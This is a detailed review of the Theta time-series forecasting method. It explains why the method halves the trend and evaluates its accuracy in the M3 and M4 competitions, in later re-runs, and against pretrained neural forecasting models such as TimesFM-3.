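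Noise in the estimated slope is another reason to shrink it. Let d be the true slope and s the standard error of the estimate. The expected squared error is s² with the full estimate and s²/4 + d²/4 with half of it, since halving reduces the noise but also misses half of the true slope. Halving is therefore better only if d is less than about 1.7 times s. Suppose quarterly output follows a random walk with a drift of 0.5 percent and shocks of about 1 percent. Halving the fitted slope then gives a more accurate drift only with 14 quarters of data or fewer. With 40 quarters, the true slope is 2.9 standard errors from zero. Noise can help explain Theta's success on short series, but it doesn't justify halving a trend that decades of data have established.

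The third explanation is that Theta averages two forecasts. One has the full trend and the other has none, so if growth continues at a slower pace, their errors tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. Averaging can help even when the errors usually have the same sign. For example, if the errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, averaging lowers the error variance by 20 percent. Castle and colleagues list damping trends and averaging forecasts as separate principles of good forecasting, but in Theta they are the same operation, so averaging is another way to explain the halved trend, not an additional benefit.

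### Series with a unit root

A series has a unit root if some part of each shock is permanent, as in a random walk. Many economic series behave at least roughly this way. Thomakos and Nikolopoulos (2009), in *The Theta Model in the Presence of a Unit Root*, report that standard theta forecasts of such series have the smallest possible mean squared error when the series also have a steady trend and the shocks to their changes are uncorrelated over time.

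This result cannot justify the halved slope. If changes are uncorrelated around a constant average, the best forecast is the last value plus the full average change. Theta as defined here adds only half the fitted slope, even when α is 1, so the two forecasts agree only if there is no drift. The result must therefore depend on extrapolating the theta lines in a way that keeps the full drift.

Thomakos and Nikolopoulos also find the best coefficient for a forecast that uses a single theta line. It equals the correlation between one period's shock and the next. The resulting forecast is the same as that of an ARIMA(1,1,0), a first-order autoregression fitted to the changes in the series:

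next change = average change + r × (latest change − average change)

Here r is the correlation. If output usually grows by 0.5 percent a quarter, has just grown by 1.5 percent, and r is 0.3, the forecast is 0.8 percent growth. A later article, *Fathoming the Theta Method for a Unit Root Process* (2012), gives formulas for the optimal weights for combining two theta lines. This work is useful for short-horizon economic forecasts because r can be positive, in which case the forecast can continue recent momentum, which standard Theta cannot do.

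### Is one half arbitrary?

If the second theta line has coefficient θ and the weights still restore the original series, the drift is (1 − 1/θ) × B, where B is the slope of the trend. The drift is zero at θ = 1, half the slope at θ = 2, and two-thirds of the slope at θ = 3. Fiorucci and colleagues call the choice of 2 "quite arbitrary" because it gives the long-term trend and the short-term behaviour equal importance in every series. Castle and colleagues also describe the halving as arbitrary, although they keep it in THIMA, their simplified version of Theta.

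Gardner finds Theta's M3 result peculiar for a method that amounts to SES with a fixed drift. Gardner knew of no other empirical study in which a method had beaten the damped trend, and Theta did much worse on a set of telecommunications data. Gardner would instead estimate the damping from each series. Gardner helped invent the damped trend and so has a stake in the comparison, but the objection is sound, because a forecast should not project the same fraction of an erratic trend as of a strong, regular one.

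Estimating the drift separately for each series has drawbacks. Fiorucci and colleagues used the M3 data to compare two versions of SES, one with the drift fixed at B/2 and one with the drift chosen to minimise past squared errors.

| M3 series | sMAPE (%), half the slope | sMAPE (%), estimated drift | MASE, half the slope | MASE, estimated drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 16.72 | 17.19 | 2.77 | 2.69 |
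| Quarterly | 9.23 | 9.40 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Monthly | 13.87 | 15.06 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All, including other | 13.08 | 13.98 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

The halved slope was more accurate than the estimated drift by sMAPE and slightly less accurate by MASE. Fiorucci and colleagues trace the disagreement to a minority of forecasts with the estimated drift that were far too low, which the sMAPE penalises heavily. The median percentage error was slightly lower with the estimated drift, at 6.21 percent compared with 6.30. Halving the slope therefore avoided some very bad forecasts but was slightly less accurate for a typical series. It is also less accurate for a series that grows steadily, such as GDP. Some later versions of the method estimate θ itself, which is less drastic than dropping the halving altogether.

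Always using half the trend also limits the error when the forecaster knows little about future growth. If the slope could turn out to be anything from zero to B, a drift of B/2 can be wrong by at most B/2 per period, while a drift of zero or B could be wrong by twice as much. This limit no longer holds if growth accelerates. Spiliotis and colleagues fitted Theta to 88 observations of an exponentially growing series and forecast the next 12. Theta could barely follow the growth whatever value of θ they used, because a straight line doesn't fit exponential growth.

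## The record in the M3 competition

Theta had the lowest average sMAPE of the 24 methods in M3, although it halves the trend in every series. Makridakis and Hibon (2000) published the results in *The M3-Competition*. But Theta's lead over its closest rival was small, and later studies that re-ran the other methods with newer software found even smaller gaps, especially for forecasts one month ahead.

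### The design

The M3 organisers filled quotas of series from different fields and frequencies, according to Njimi and Mélard's *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series*. The International Institute of Forecasters lists the 3,003 series by type, and the University of Nicosia gives their minimum lengths.

| Type of series | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | Total |
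|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomic | 146 | 204 | 474 | 4 | 828 |
| Industry | 102 | 83 | 334 | 0 | 519 |
| Macroeconomic | 83 | 336 | 312 | 0 | 731 |
| Finance | 58 | 76 | 145 | 29 | 308 |
| Demographic | 245 | 57 | 111 | 0 | 413 |
| Other | 11 | 0 | 52 | 141 | 204 |
| Total | 645 | 756 | 1,428 | 174 | 3,003 |
| Minimum observations | 14 | 16 | 48 | 60 | |
| Periods to forecast | 6 | 8 | 18 | 8 | |

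The published overall average weights every forecast equally, so a monthly series, which has three times as many forecasts as a yearly one, counts three times as much. Monthly series make up less than half of the collection but account for 69 percent of the forecasts. Macroeconomic series account for 24 percent of the forecasts.

### Accuracy by horizon

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reprints the scores of seven methods. One is Holt's method, which is exponential smoothing with an undamped trend. Another, the Box–Jenkins entry, chose for each series an ARIMA model, which forecasts from past values and past errors. A third was an automatic neural network program.

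| sMAPE (%) | 1 step | 2 steps | 6 steps | 18 steps | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| Damped trend | 8.8 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Box–Jenkins | 9.2 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Neural network | 9.0 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| SES | 9.5 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Holt | 9.0 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 20.2 | 14.6 |
| Naive2 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 20.7 | 15.5 |

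One step ahead, Theta's error was 20 percent lower than that of Naive2, 12 percent lower than that of SES and about 5 percent lower than that of the damped trend. At two steps, the gaps were 15, 9 and 4 percent. Holt's method, which uses a full trend, beat SES, which uses none, at one and two steps but was less accurate from the third step on. Theta, which combines a half trend with other features, beat both at the shortest horizons.

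The columns cover different sets of series. All 3,003 series have forecasts up to six steps ahead, but the yearly series end there, and only the monthly series continue past eight. This is why Theta's sMAPE falls from 14.0 percent at six steps to 12.0 percent at eight. The one-step column combines forecasts for the next month, quarter and year, so 8.4 percent is not a typical error for any of them.

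According to Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos, Theta ranked first on the quarterly and monthly series, second on the "other" series and in the top five on the yearly ones. On the monthly series its sMAPE was 13.85 percent, barely below the 13.86 of ForecastPro, a commercial program. A second commercial program, ForecastX, followed at 14.45, then Comb (the average of SES, Holt and damped trend) at 14.48 and the damped trend at 14.59.

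### The winning entry and standard Theta

Theta's overall sMAPE was 13.01 percent, 0.18 points below ForecastPro's 13.19. The two were practically level on the monthly series, so nearly all of Theta's lead came from the other frequencies. Theta's inventors used the standard version only for the monthly series. For the rest, they chose other coefficients and other ways of extrapolating the lines. Most software runs the standard version, which therefore contributed little to that lead.

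Fiorucci and colleagues later ran standard Theta and several rival methods on all the series, and gave each method the same seasonal adjustment. ETS in the table is a program that picks a form of exponential smoothing for each series, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The first row shows the original entry's scores by frequency, as reproduced by Spiliotis and colleagues.

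| sMAPE (%) | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta, original M3 entry | 16.90 | 8.96 | 13.85 | 4.41 | 13.01 |
| Standard Theta, re-run | 16.74 | 9.23 | 13.83 | 4.93 | 13.05 |
| Damped trend, re-run | 17.07 | 9.79 | 13.96 | 4.30 | 13.24 |
| ETS, re-run | 16.89 | 9.80 | 14.04 | 4.34 | 13.28 |
| SES, re-run | 17.78 | 9.77 | 14.17 | 6.30 | 13.53 |
| Naive2, re-run | 17.88 | 10.02 | 16.76 | 6.30 | 15.38 |

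Standard Theta would still have won M3, with an overall score of 13.05. On the quarterly series, which include 336 of the 731 macroeconomic series, it was 3 percent less accurate than the original entry but about 6 percent more accurate than the damped trend and ETS. On the "other" series, both of those methods beat it by more than 10 percent.

When Fiorucci and colleagues re-ran the standard smoothing methods on the M3 data, the errors were lower than in the original competition. The damped trend's monthly sMAPE fell from 14.59% to 13.96%, which cut Theta's lead over it from 5.1% to 0.9%. Theta's lead over SES on the same series fell from 9.5% to 2.4%. Seasonal adjustment may explain part of the change, because Fiorucci and colleagues tested for seasonality at Theta's 90% confidence level with every method, while they believe M3 used 95% for its benchmarks. Newer software may also estimate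 the smoothing parameters better. Either way, much of Theta's original lead over these methods seems to have come from how they were run in M3.

Theta's overall lead nearly disappears under MASE. In the re-run, standard Theta and ETS both score 1.16, and the damped trend scores 1.17. Theta still leads on the quarterly series, with 1.12 against 1.17 for the damped trend and 1.18 for ETS.

### Other measures of error

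Hyndman recalculated the M3 scores from the entrants' original forecasts, adding the MASE and the ordinary mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the outcome alone.

| Method | MASE | MAPE (%) | Recalculated sMAPE (%) | Published sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 1.39 | 17.42 | 12.76 | 13.01 |
| ForecastPro | 1.47 | 18.00 | 13.06 | 13.19 |
| ForecastX | 1.42 | 17.35 | 13.09 | 13.49 |
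| Box–Jenkins | 1.54 | 19.13 | 13.72 | 14.01 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 1.40 | 17.68 | 12.77 | – |

Theta is first among the original entries by sMAPE and MASE, but ForecastX is slightly ahead by MAPE. The last row is Hyndman's combination, a simple average of forecasts from two automatic programs. It nearly ties with Theta on sMAPE and MASE, but Hyndman computed it long after the outcomes were public.

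Hyndman could not explain why the recalculated sMAPEs were usually a little lower than the published ones. For Theta, the difference comes from the weighting. Weighting the four frequency scores by number of forecasts gives the published average of 13.01, while weighting them by number of series gives 12.73, close to Hyndman's 12.76. Hyndman's code averages the errors within each series first, so a yearly series counts as much as a monthly one. For the same reason, Hyndman's MASE for Theta is 1.39, while Fiorucci and colleagues report 1.16. Scores from different M3 studies are comparable only if the studies averaged in the same way.

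A few very large errors also affect the sMAPE ranking. When Fiorucci and colleagues used the median error instead of the mean, ETS, ARIMA and the damped trend all did better relative to the other methods. Theta's advantage therefore comes partly from avoiding very large errors. This is useful in a benchmark that runs unattended on thousands of series, but it matters less to someone who forecasts a single series and can see when a forecast is absurd.

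### Macroeconomic series

Spiliotis and colleagues write that Theta outperformed its competitors particularly on monthly series and on microeconomic data, such as company sales. They do not single out macroeconomic series, and errors on those series are so small that the overall averages are a poor guide to Theta's accuracy on them.

Njimi and Mélard give errors by type for two programs that fit ARIMA models automatically. One is an improved version of an M3 entrant, and the other, TRAMO, is part of a seasonal-adjustment package from the Bank of Spain. The table shows the range between the two programs' errors.

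| sMAPE (%) | Yearly, 1 step | Yearly, 2 steps | Quarterly, 1 step | Quarterly, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic | 2.4–2.6 | 3.7–3.9 | 2.5–2.6 | 3.0 |
| Demographic | 4.9–5.4 | 6.1–6.3 | 5.1–6.9 | 7.2–8.8 |
| Industry | 9.6–10.8 | 11.8–12.7 | 5.8–6.6 | 6.3–7.7 |
| Microeconomic | 11.5–12.3 | 15.7–16.2 | 7.6–10.2 | 8.6–10.8 |
| Finance | 17.0–17.2 | 20.1–20.6 | 5.1–5.8 | 8.8–9.1 |

Macroeconomic series make up 30 percent of the yearly and quarterly series but account for only 11 percent of the total one-step error with either program. A method that cut its macroeconomic errors by a tenth and changed nothing else would lower its average error over these series by about 1 percent. The imbalance is even greater in the monthly data, because the one-step error on microeconomic series is about 25 percent. A method can therefore come first in M3 by forecasting erratic sales figures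 well, even if it forecasts GDP poorly.

The two ARIMA programs were also similarly accurate on macroeconomic series. Their one-step errors differed by less than 0.2 points on both yearly and quarterly data, and Njimi and Mélard found no statistically significant difference at one or two steps ahead. With gaps this small, a forecaster would need many macroeconomic series or many forecast dates to show that one competent method is better than another.

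### Are the differences statistically significant?

M3's organisers drew their conclusions from average scores without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) tested this in *The M3 Competition*. With 24 methods, some will look good by luck, so they used multiple-comparison procedures, which allow for the number of methods. One procedure ranks the methods on each series, averages each method's ranks and puts an interval around each average. Two methods differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap.

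Statistical tests of the M3 results showed that some methods were significantly more accurate than others. They also confirmed that complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones, and that different error measures produced significantly similar rankings. However, they did not confirm one of M3's best-known conclusions, that a combination of methods is more accurate than the methods in it.

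Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, replied that Koning and colleagues had tested the wrong hypothesis. They asked whether Comb was more accurate than even its best component. A forecaster rarely knows beforehand which component will be best, so the useful comparison is with a typical component, and Comb's error in M3 was 4.7 percent lower than the typical component's. Armstrong also listed 30 comparisons from before M3 in which combining had reduced error, by an average of 12.5 percent relative to the typical component.

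Armstrong also disputed the finding on error measures, because readers might conclude from it that the choice of measure matters little. In earlier work, he and Fred Collopy had found that the most accurate extrapolation method varied substantially with the measure, especially when there were few series. Both findings can be true, because rankings of 24 methods can agree broadly even when the top places change, as they do when ForecastX overtakes Theta on MAPE.

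Armstrong argues more broadly that researchers should drop significance tests and report effect sizes, with confidence intervals and replications. The point about combining is convincing. But the size of an effect does not show whether it would recur, and Theta's lead of 0.01 points over ForecastPro on 1,428 monthly series might not. A confidence interval for the difference would address this, so Armstrong's recommendation leads to much the same check as a significance test. Theta's larger leads are better supported, since Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos report that its advantage over SES and the damped trend was statistically significant in many cases. Neither a test nor an interval can correct for poorly run rival methods, though, and the re-runs suggest that this was the bigger problem.

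### The 2018 re-test, one month ahead

Makridakis and colleagues later tested eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series that an earlier machine-learning study had selected. Each series had 81 to 126 months of data. They withheld the last 18 months of each series and forecast them both one month ahead from a rolling origin and all 18 months from a fixed origin.

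| sMAPE (%) | One step | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.19 | 9.07 | 10.98 | 13.74 |
| Comb | 7.27 | 8.95 | 10.57 | 13.38 |
| Damped trend | 7.30 | 8.96 | 10.63 | 13.46 |
| Theta | 7.31 | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 |
| ARIMA | 7.34 | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 |
| SES | 7.36 | 9.17 | 10.85 | 13.77 |
| Holt | 7.41 | 9.07 | 11.18 | 14.29 |
| Naive2 | 8.59 | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 |

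One month ahead, Theta ranked fourth, and only 0.22 points separated the best and worst of the seven methods other than Naive2. All seven beat Naive2 by about 14 to 16 percent. Theta led only from the seventh month on, and even in months 13 to 18 its lead over Comb was just 1.4 percent. The one-step scores are for untransformed data. A power transformation, which reduces the influence of large values, changed them little, lowering Theta's score to 7.23 and that of ETS to 7.12. The one-step MASE scores were similarly close, between 0.47 and 0.49 for every method except Naive2.

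In the original results, by contrast, Theta's one-step error was 12 percent lower than that of SES and 5 percent lower than that of the damped trend. Several design differences help explain this.

More than half of the series behind the original one-step figures were not monthly, and the trend affects a one-step forecast more when each period is longer. For a monthly series that grows by 3 percent a year, with α at 0.5, the drift formula implies that Theta adds about 0.25 percent to the SES forecast for the next month, which is negligible beside an average error of 7 percent. If the same series were annual, Theta would add about 3 percent at one step. The formula also explains why Theta's advantage over SES grew with the horizon in the re-test, since the addition to the monthly series would reach about 2.4 percent at 18 months.

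The original table uses forecasts submitted in the 1990s, while the re-test ran every method with modern software. It also applied the same seasonal adjustment to every method except ETS and ARIMA, which model seasonality themselves. These changes helped SES and the damped trend more than Theta, as in the re-runs by Fiorucci and colleagues. The re-test also left out the shorter monthly series, which removed many of the cases where a method has little data for estimating a trend or a smoothing parameter.

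M3 scored a single one-step forecast per series, 3,003 in all. The re-test scored 18 per series, 18,810 in all, so its results depend less on what happened in any one month.

For monthly data, the re-test is the better guide to one-step accuracy, and it gives no reason to prefer Theta to SES, the damped trend or Comb. It provides no evidence on quarterly or annual data, for which the best M3 evidence is the re-run of standard Theta. Theta had a clear lead on the quarterly series, but that lead is an average over eight quarters and doesn't show how Theta did in the first one or two.

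In the re-test, Comb's one-step error was 1.2 percent below the average error of its three components and slightly below that of the best one, the damped trend. This fits Armstrong's view in the dispute about combining forecasts, but the 1.2 percent gain was much smaller than the 4.7 percent in M3.

### Neural networks on the M3 data

The M3 series were also used to test early neural networks. The one in M3 itself did about as well as Box–Jenkins. A later contest, NN3, used a subset of the monthly series to compare 22 neural-network and related methods with 11 statistical ones. Nikolopoulos, one of Theta's inventors, co-wrote the 2011 report on the results. Averaged over 18 months, Theta's sMAPE was 14.89 percent, second to that of a new and complex statistical method. The best neural network scored 15.18 percent and the damped trend 15.90 percent. Theta came first by MASE, but the best neural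 network was slightly ahead by median relative error, which compares each method's errors with a benchmark's.

Makridakis and colleagues began the 2018 study after reading a paper that reported remarkably accurate neural-network forecasts of stock prices. They asked for the details they needed to replicate it but got no answer. They complained that most papers on machine-learning forecasts did not compare them with simple statistical methods, or even with a naive forecast. In their own one-step test, the two best networks had sMAPEs of 8.17 and 8.39 percent, only a little better than Naive2. An LSTM, a network designed to retain information over long sequences, had an sMAPE of 11.67 percent.

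Makridakis and colleagues chose how to prepare the data by checking which treatment worked best for one of the networks on the withheld months, an advantage no real forecaster would have. Even with the treatment that gave the lowest sMAPE, that network's error was 7.96 percent, compared with 7.31 percent for Theta. But each network learned from a single series of about a hundred observations, far too few for a flexible method to separate pattern from noise. The results are a fair test of that practice, which was common at the time, but not of later systems that learn from thousands of series at once.

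## The record in M4 and in later comparisons

Theta won only M3, though people sometimes credit it with winning M4. Slawek Smyl of Uber won M4 with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. The organisers ran Theta as one of their benchmarks, and it came 18th. Two researchers in Athens came eighth with a version that transforms the data first. Researchers have more recently compared Theta with large neural networks trained in advance on many series.

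### How M4 differed from M3

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018. According to *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020), the organisers drew its 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000.

| Frequency | Series | Fewest observations | Periods to forecast | Share of series (%) | Share of forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 6 | 23.0 | 10.8 |
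| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 8 | 24.0 | 15.0 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 18 | 48.0 | 67.6 |
| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 13 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 14 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 48 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The last two columns matter because M4 weighted every series equally, while M3 weighted every forecast equally. Yearly series therefore count for 23 percent of an M4 score, instead of the 11 percent they would under M3's weighting, so weak yearly forecasts hurt a method's overall score more.

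*Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) lists 3,903 yearly and 5,315 quarterly macroeconomic series in M4, compared with 83 and 336 in M3. But macroeconomic series make up only 22 percent of M4's quarterly series, half their share in M3. Castle and colleagues note that the series are anonymous and cover unknown, differing periods. Entrants therefore could not use any knowledge of the economy.

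The M4 organisers' own methods included random walks, SES, Holt's method, the damped trend, Comb, the standard version of Theta and two simple neural networks, with ETS and ARIMA as further standards of comparison. They measured the entrants' improvements against Comb alone, not against Theta, which had won M3.

### Theta's scores

The organisers' final scores for the main methods were as follows.

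| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | OWA | OWA, yearly | OWA, quarterly | OWA, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid (1st) | 11.37 | 1.54 | 0.821 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 |
| Box–Cox Theta (8th) | 11.99 | 1.60 | 0.861 | 0.788 | 0.898 | 0.905 |
| Theta (18th) | 12.31 | 1.70 | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.917 | 0.907 |
| Comb (19th) | 12.55 | 1.66 | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.920 |
| Damped trend | 12.66 | 1.68 | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.924 |
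| Naive2 | 13.56 | 1.91 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Theta and Comb practically tied, with Theta's sMAPE 2 percent lower and its MASE 2 percent higher. Smyl's hybrid had an OWA 8.5 percent lower than Theta's. The hybrid fits exponential smoothing to each series but trains its neural network on many series together, which avoids the shortage of data that had limited the networks in the 2018 re-test on M3.

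Agathangelou and colleagues counted only 17 entries that beat the benchmarks. According to Makridakis and colleagues, 12 of those were combinations of mostly statistical methods. No entry that relied purely on machine learning beat them. Theta placed 18th of 61, which is respectable for a method that takes a few lines of code, but it was no longer ahead of the other simple methods.

The quarterly results in M4 are the most awkward for Theta's reputation, because standard Theta had its clearest lead in the M3 re-run on quarterly series. Comb and the damped trend both had quarterly OWAs about 3 percent lower than Theta's. M4 has more than 30 times as many quarterly series as M3, so its result deserves more weight, and it suggests that Theta's lead in M3 depended on that particular set of series.

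Theta did relatively better on monthly data, where it was slightly ahead of Comb. *M4 forecasting competition*, beam's re-analysis of the 25 best methods, also found that rankings depend heavily on frequency. Even first place changed with how the frequencies were pooled.

Castle and colleagues found the random walk very hard to beat on daily series, as one would expect from largely financial data. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) re-ran Theta on all of M4 and reported a daily sMAPE of 3.06 percent, compared with 3.05 percent for Naive2. The competition's winner, Smyl's hybrid, was less accurate than Theta on daily series, with a MASE of 3.45 against Theta's 3.33 in *FFORMPP* (2019).

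*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) checked whether large average gains on the 48,000 monthly series hid erratic performance. It treated each method's improvement over Naive2 like an investment return and compared the average return with its variability. By MASE, Smyl's hybrid was also the most robust method, so its lead did not come from a few very large gains.

### Macroeconomic series in M4

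*Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods* (Sekitani and Murakami, 2022) gives scores by type of series. Several rows in its table have the wrong method names, but the overall averages show which method each row belongs to. Its MASE figures differ from the organisers', so only its sMAPE figures are usable.

| sMAPE (%) | Macroeconomic | Microeconomic | All series |
|---|---|---|---|
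| Theta | 12.8 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Comb | 13.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Naive2 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 13.6 |

Theta's error on macroeconomic series was 10 percent lower than Naive2's and 4 percent lower than Comb's, about the same margins as across all series. These averages weight every forecast equally, so monthly series dominate them, which favours Theta. The table doesn't show whether Theta also beat Comb on quarterly macroeconomic data.

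The size of the errors is also a reason for caution. An average error near 13 percent, even over horizons of up to 18 months, implies that many of M4's macroeconomic series are far more volatile than GDP or consumer prices.

### Theta after a Box–Cox transformation

Legaki and Koutsouri, of the National Technical University of Athens, entered a version of Theta that first applies a Box–Cox transformation, a family of transformations that runs from logarithms to the original data. With y for the seasonally adjusted series,

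y(λ) = (y^λ − 1) / λ

Legaki and Koutsouri limited λ to the range from 0 to 1. At 0 the transformation is the logarithm, and at 1 it only subtracts 1 from each value. The forecaster runs Theta on the transformed series, then reverses the transformation and restores the seasonal pattern. Their entry had an OWA 4.1 percent lower than Comb's and placed highest among the entries that were neither combinations nor hybrids.

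*Forecasting with sktime* compares the two versions of Theta on the same data.

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE, Theta (%) | 14.37 | 10.32 | 13.01 |
| sMAPE, Box–Cox Theta (%) | 13.24 | 10.15 | 12.99 |
| MASE, Theta | 3.28 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| MASE, Box–Cox Theta | 2.95 | 1.19 | 0.96 |

The log transformation cut sMAPE by 8 percent for yearly series, 2 percent for quarterly series and almost nothing for monthly series. Yearly series account for more than four-fifths of the overall gain. This makes sense because logarithms straighten the upward curve of steady percentage growth, which Theta's straight line misses, and that curve is much more visible over 30 years than over 30 months.

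When Castle and colleagues estimated λ for each series, the values clustered near 0 and 1, so the choice is usually between logarithms and the original data. THIMA.log, a version of their THIMA that mostly uses logarithms, had an OWA of 0.865, the same as their ninth-placed entry. Two of the organisers, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, entered a modified Theta called 4Theta, which was ineligible for a prize according to the organisers' *M4 methods* page.

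### One and two steps ahead

M4's official scores average over the whole forecast period, so the first year makes up only a sixth of the score for a yearly series, and the first month an eighteenth of the score for a monthly one. The rolling one-year-ahead forecasts by Castle and colleagues are more informative about short horizons. In those forecasts, Theta and two logarithmic variants were more accurate than the random walk at almost all 12 origins.

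Taking logarithms probably helps less when forecasting one step ahead. Suppose a series of 20 annual observations has grown by exactly 3 percent a year and ends at 100, and α is 1. If that growth continues, the series will reach 103 after one year and 119.4 after six.

| Years ahead | Standard Theta | Theta on logarithms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.1 | 101.5 | 103.0 |
| 6 | 106.8 | 109.3 | 119.4 |

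Taking logarithms brings the forecast closer by 0.4 points at one year and 2.5 points at six. The gain grows about sevenfold, while the typical error from random shocks to a series grows only about 2.4 times (the square root of six). So the 8 percent improvement on M4's yearly series probably overstates the gain one year ahead.

Castle and colleagues had a similar problem with their own entry. Its last stage re-estimates a model, treating the initial forecasts as data. This improved accuracy over the full horizon for seasonal series, but at very short horizons the new forecasts were less accurate than the initial ones, so they averaged the two for the first two steps. A method's overall M4 score is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy one or two steps ahead.

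### Tourism, retail sales and financial assets

*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) reports a separate contest that tested Theta and other methods on 518 yearly, 427 quarterly and 366 monthly tourism series. Methods that used only a series' own past were more accurate than models with explanatory variables. Automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA programs did well on seasonal data. The naive (random walk) forecast was hard to beat on yearly data, so it is worth running alongside Theta when the data are annual.

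M5, held in 2020, used daily unit sales at Walmart stores. Its 30,490 lowest-level series each cover one product in one store, and many contain long runs of zeros. The organisers did not include Theta among their benchmarks. Entrants could also use prices and calendar events, which single-series methods such as Theta cannot use. The results are relevant to retailers but have almost no bearing on forecasts of inflation or output.

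M6 began in 2022 and lasted a year. For each of 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds, entrants forecast the probability that its return over the next four weeks would rank in each fifth of the group. They also chose investments. The benchmark gave every asset a 20 percent chance of landing in each fifth. Theta was not part of this contest either, and it would have needed a good deal of adaptation because it forecasts the level of a series, not its rank among others.

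### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a large neural network trained on a huge collection of series that can forecast a new series without further training. Google released one of the newest, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3 and four other pretrained models against Theta on 1,000 monthly M4 series, using M4's official 18-month test period. They also scored the forecasts that the best M4 entrants had submitted in 2018.

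| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-placed M4 entry | 7.82 | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 7.98 | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 8.04 | 0.916 | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 8.11 | 0.917 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 8.05 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 8.15 | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 8.16 | 0.929 | 0.868 |
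| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 8.40 | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Comb | 8.50 | 0.982 | 0.911 |
| Box–Cox Theta | 8.51 | 0.995 | 0.917 |
| Theta | 8.59 | 1.006 | 0.926 |
| Naive2 | 9.22 | 1.092 | 1.000 |

TimesFM-3's MASE was 8 percent lower than Theta's, but a plain average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA closed that gap. Four M4 entries from 2018 were still more accurate than every pretrained model. TimesFM-3's advantage over Theta was also smaller on individual series than the averages suggest. When Ebrahim and colleagues forecast from up to three dates per series, TimesFM-3 beat Theta on 57 percent of the series.

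Theta does worse in this table than it did in M4, where it beat Comb on monthly data. The sample includes only series with at least ten years of history, and the M4 entries' scores on this sample differ from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03. So gaps of 0.01 or 0.02, such as the one between Theta and Comb here, are too small to mean much.

The amount of history made a surprising difference. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the test after cutting off all but the most recent months.

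| MASE | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.003 | 1.006 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |

Data beyond four years barely helped Theta, while the other methods kept improving. This is probably because Theta fits one straight line and one fixed seasonal pattern to the whole history, and the early years may not resemble the present. The pretrained models had their largest lead, about 9 to 11 percent, with only two years of data, perhaps because they draw on patterns learned from other series.

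In the same study, Ebrahim and colleagues simulated an extreme form of the seasonal problem, using monthly series whose seasonal pattern drifts over time. Theta's MASE on these series rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200, because the estimated seasonal factors averaged in old patterns that no longer applied. Official seasonal adjustment lets the pattern evolve, so this failure matters less when forecasting adjusted data.

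Theta's prediction intervals were also too narrow. On the M4 series, its 80 percent intervals contained the outcome 72 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for TimesFM-3.

The M4 part of the study does not separate the first month from the other 17. In the simulations, Ebrahim and colleagues did score the first step separately, and the average rankings within each type of process were the same for that step as over 12 steps. So there is no sign that Theta's disadvantage disappears at short horizons, though this evidence comes from artificial data.

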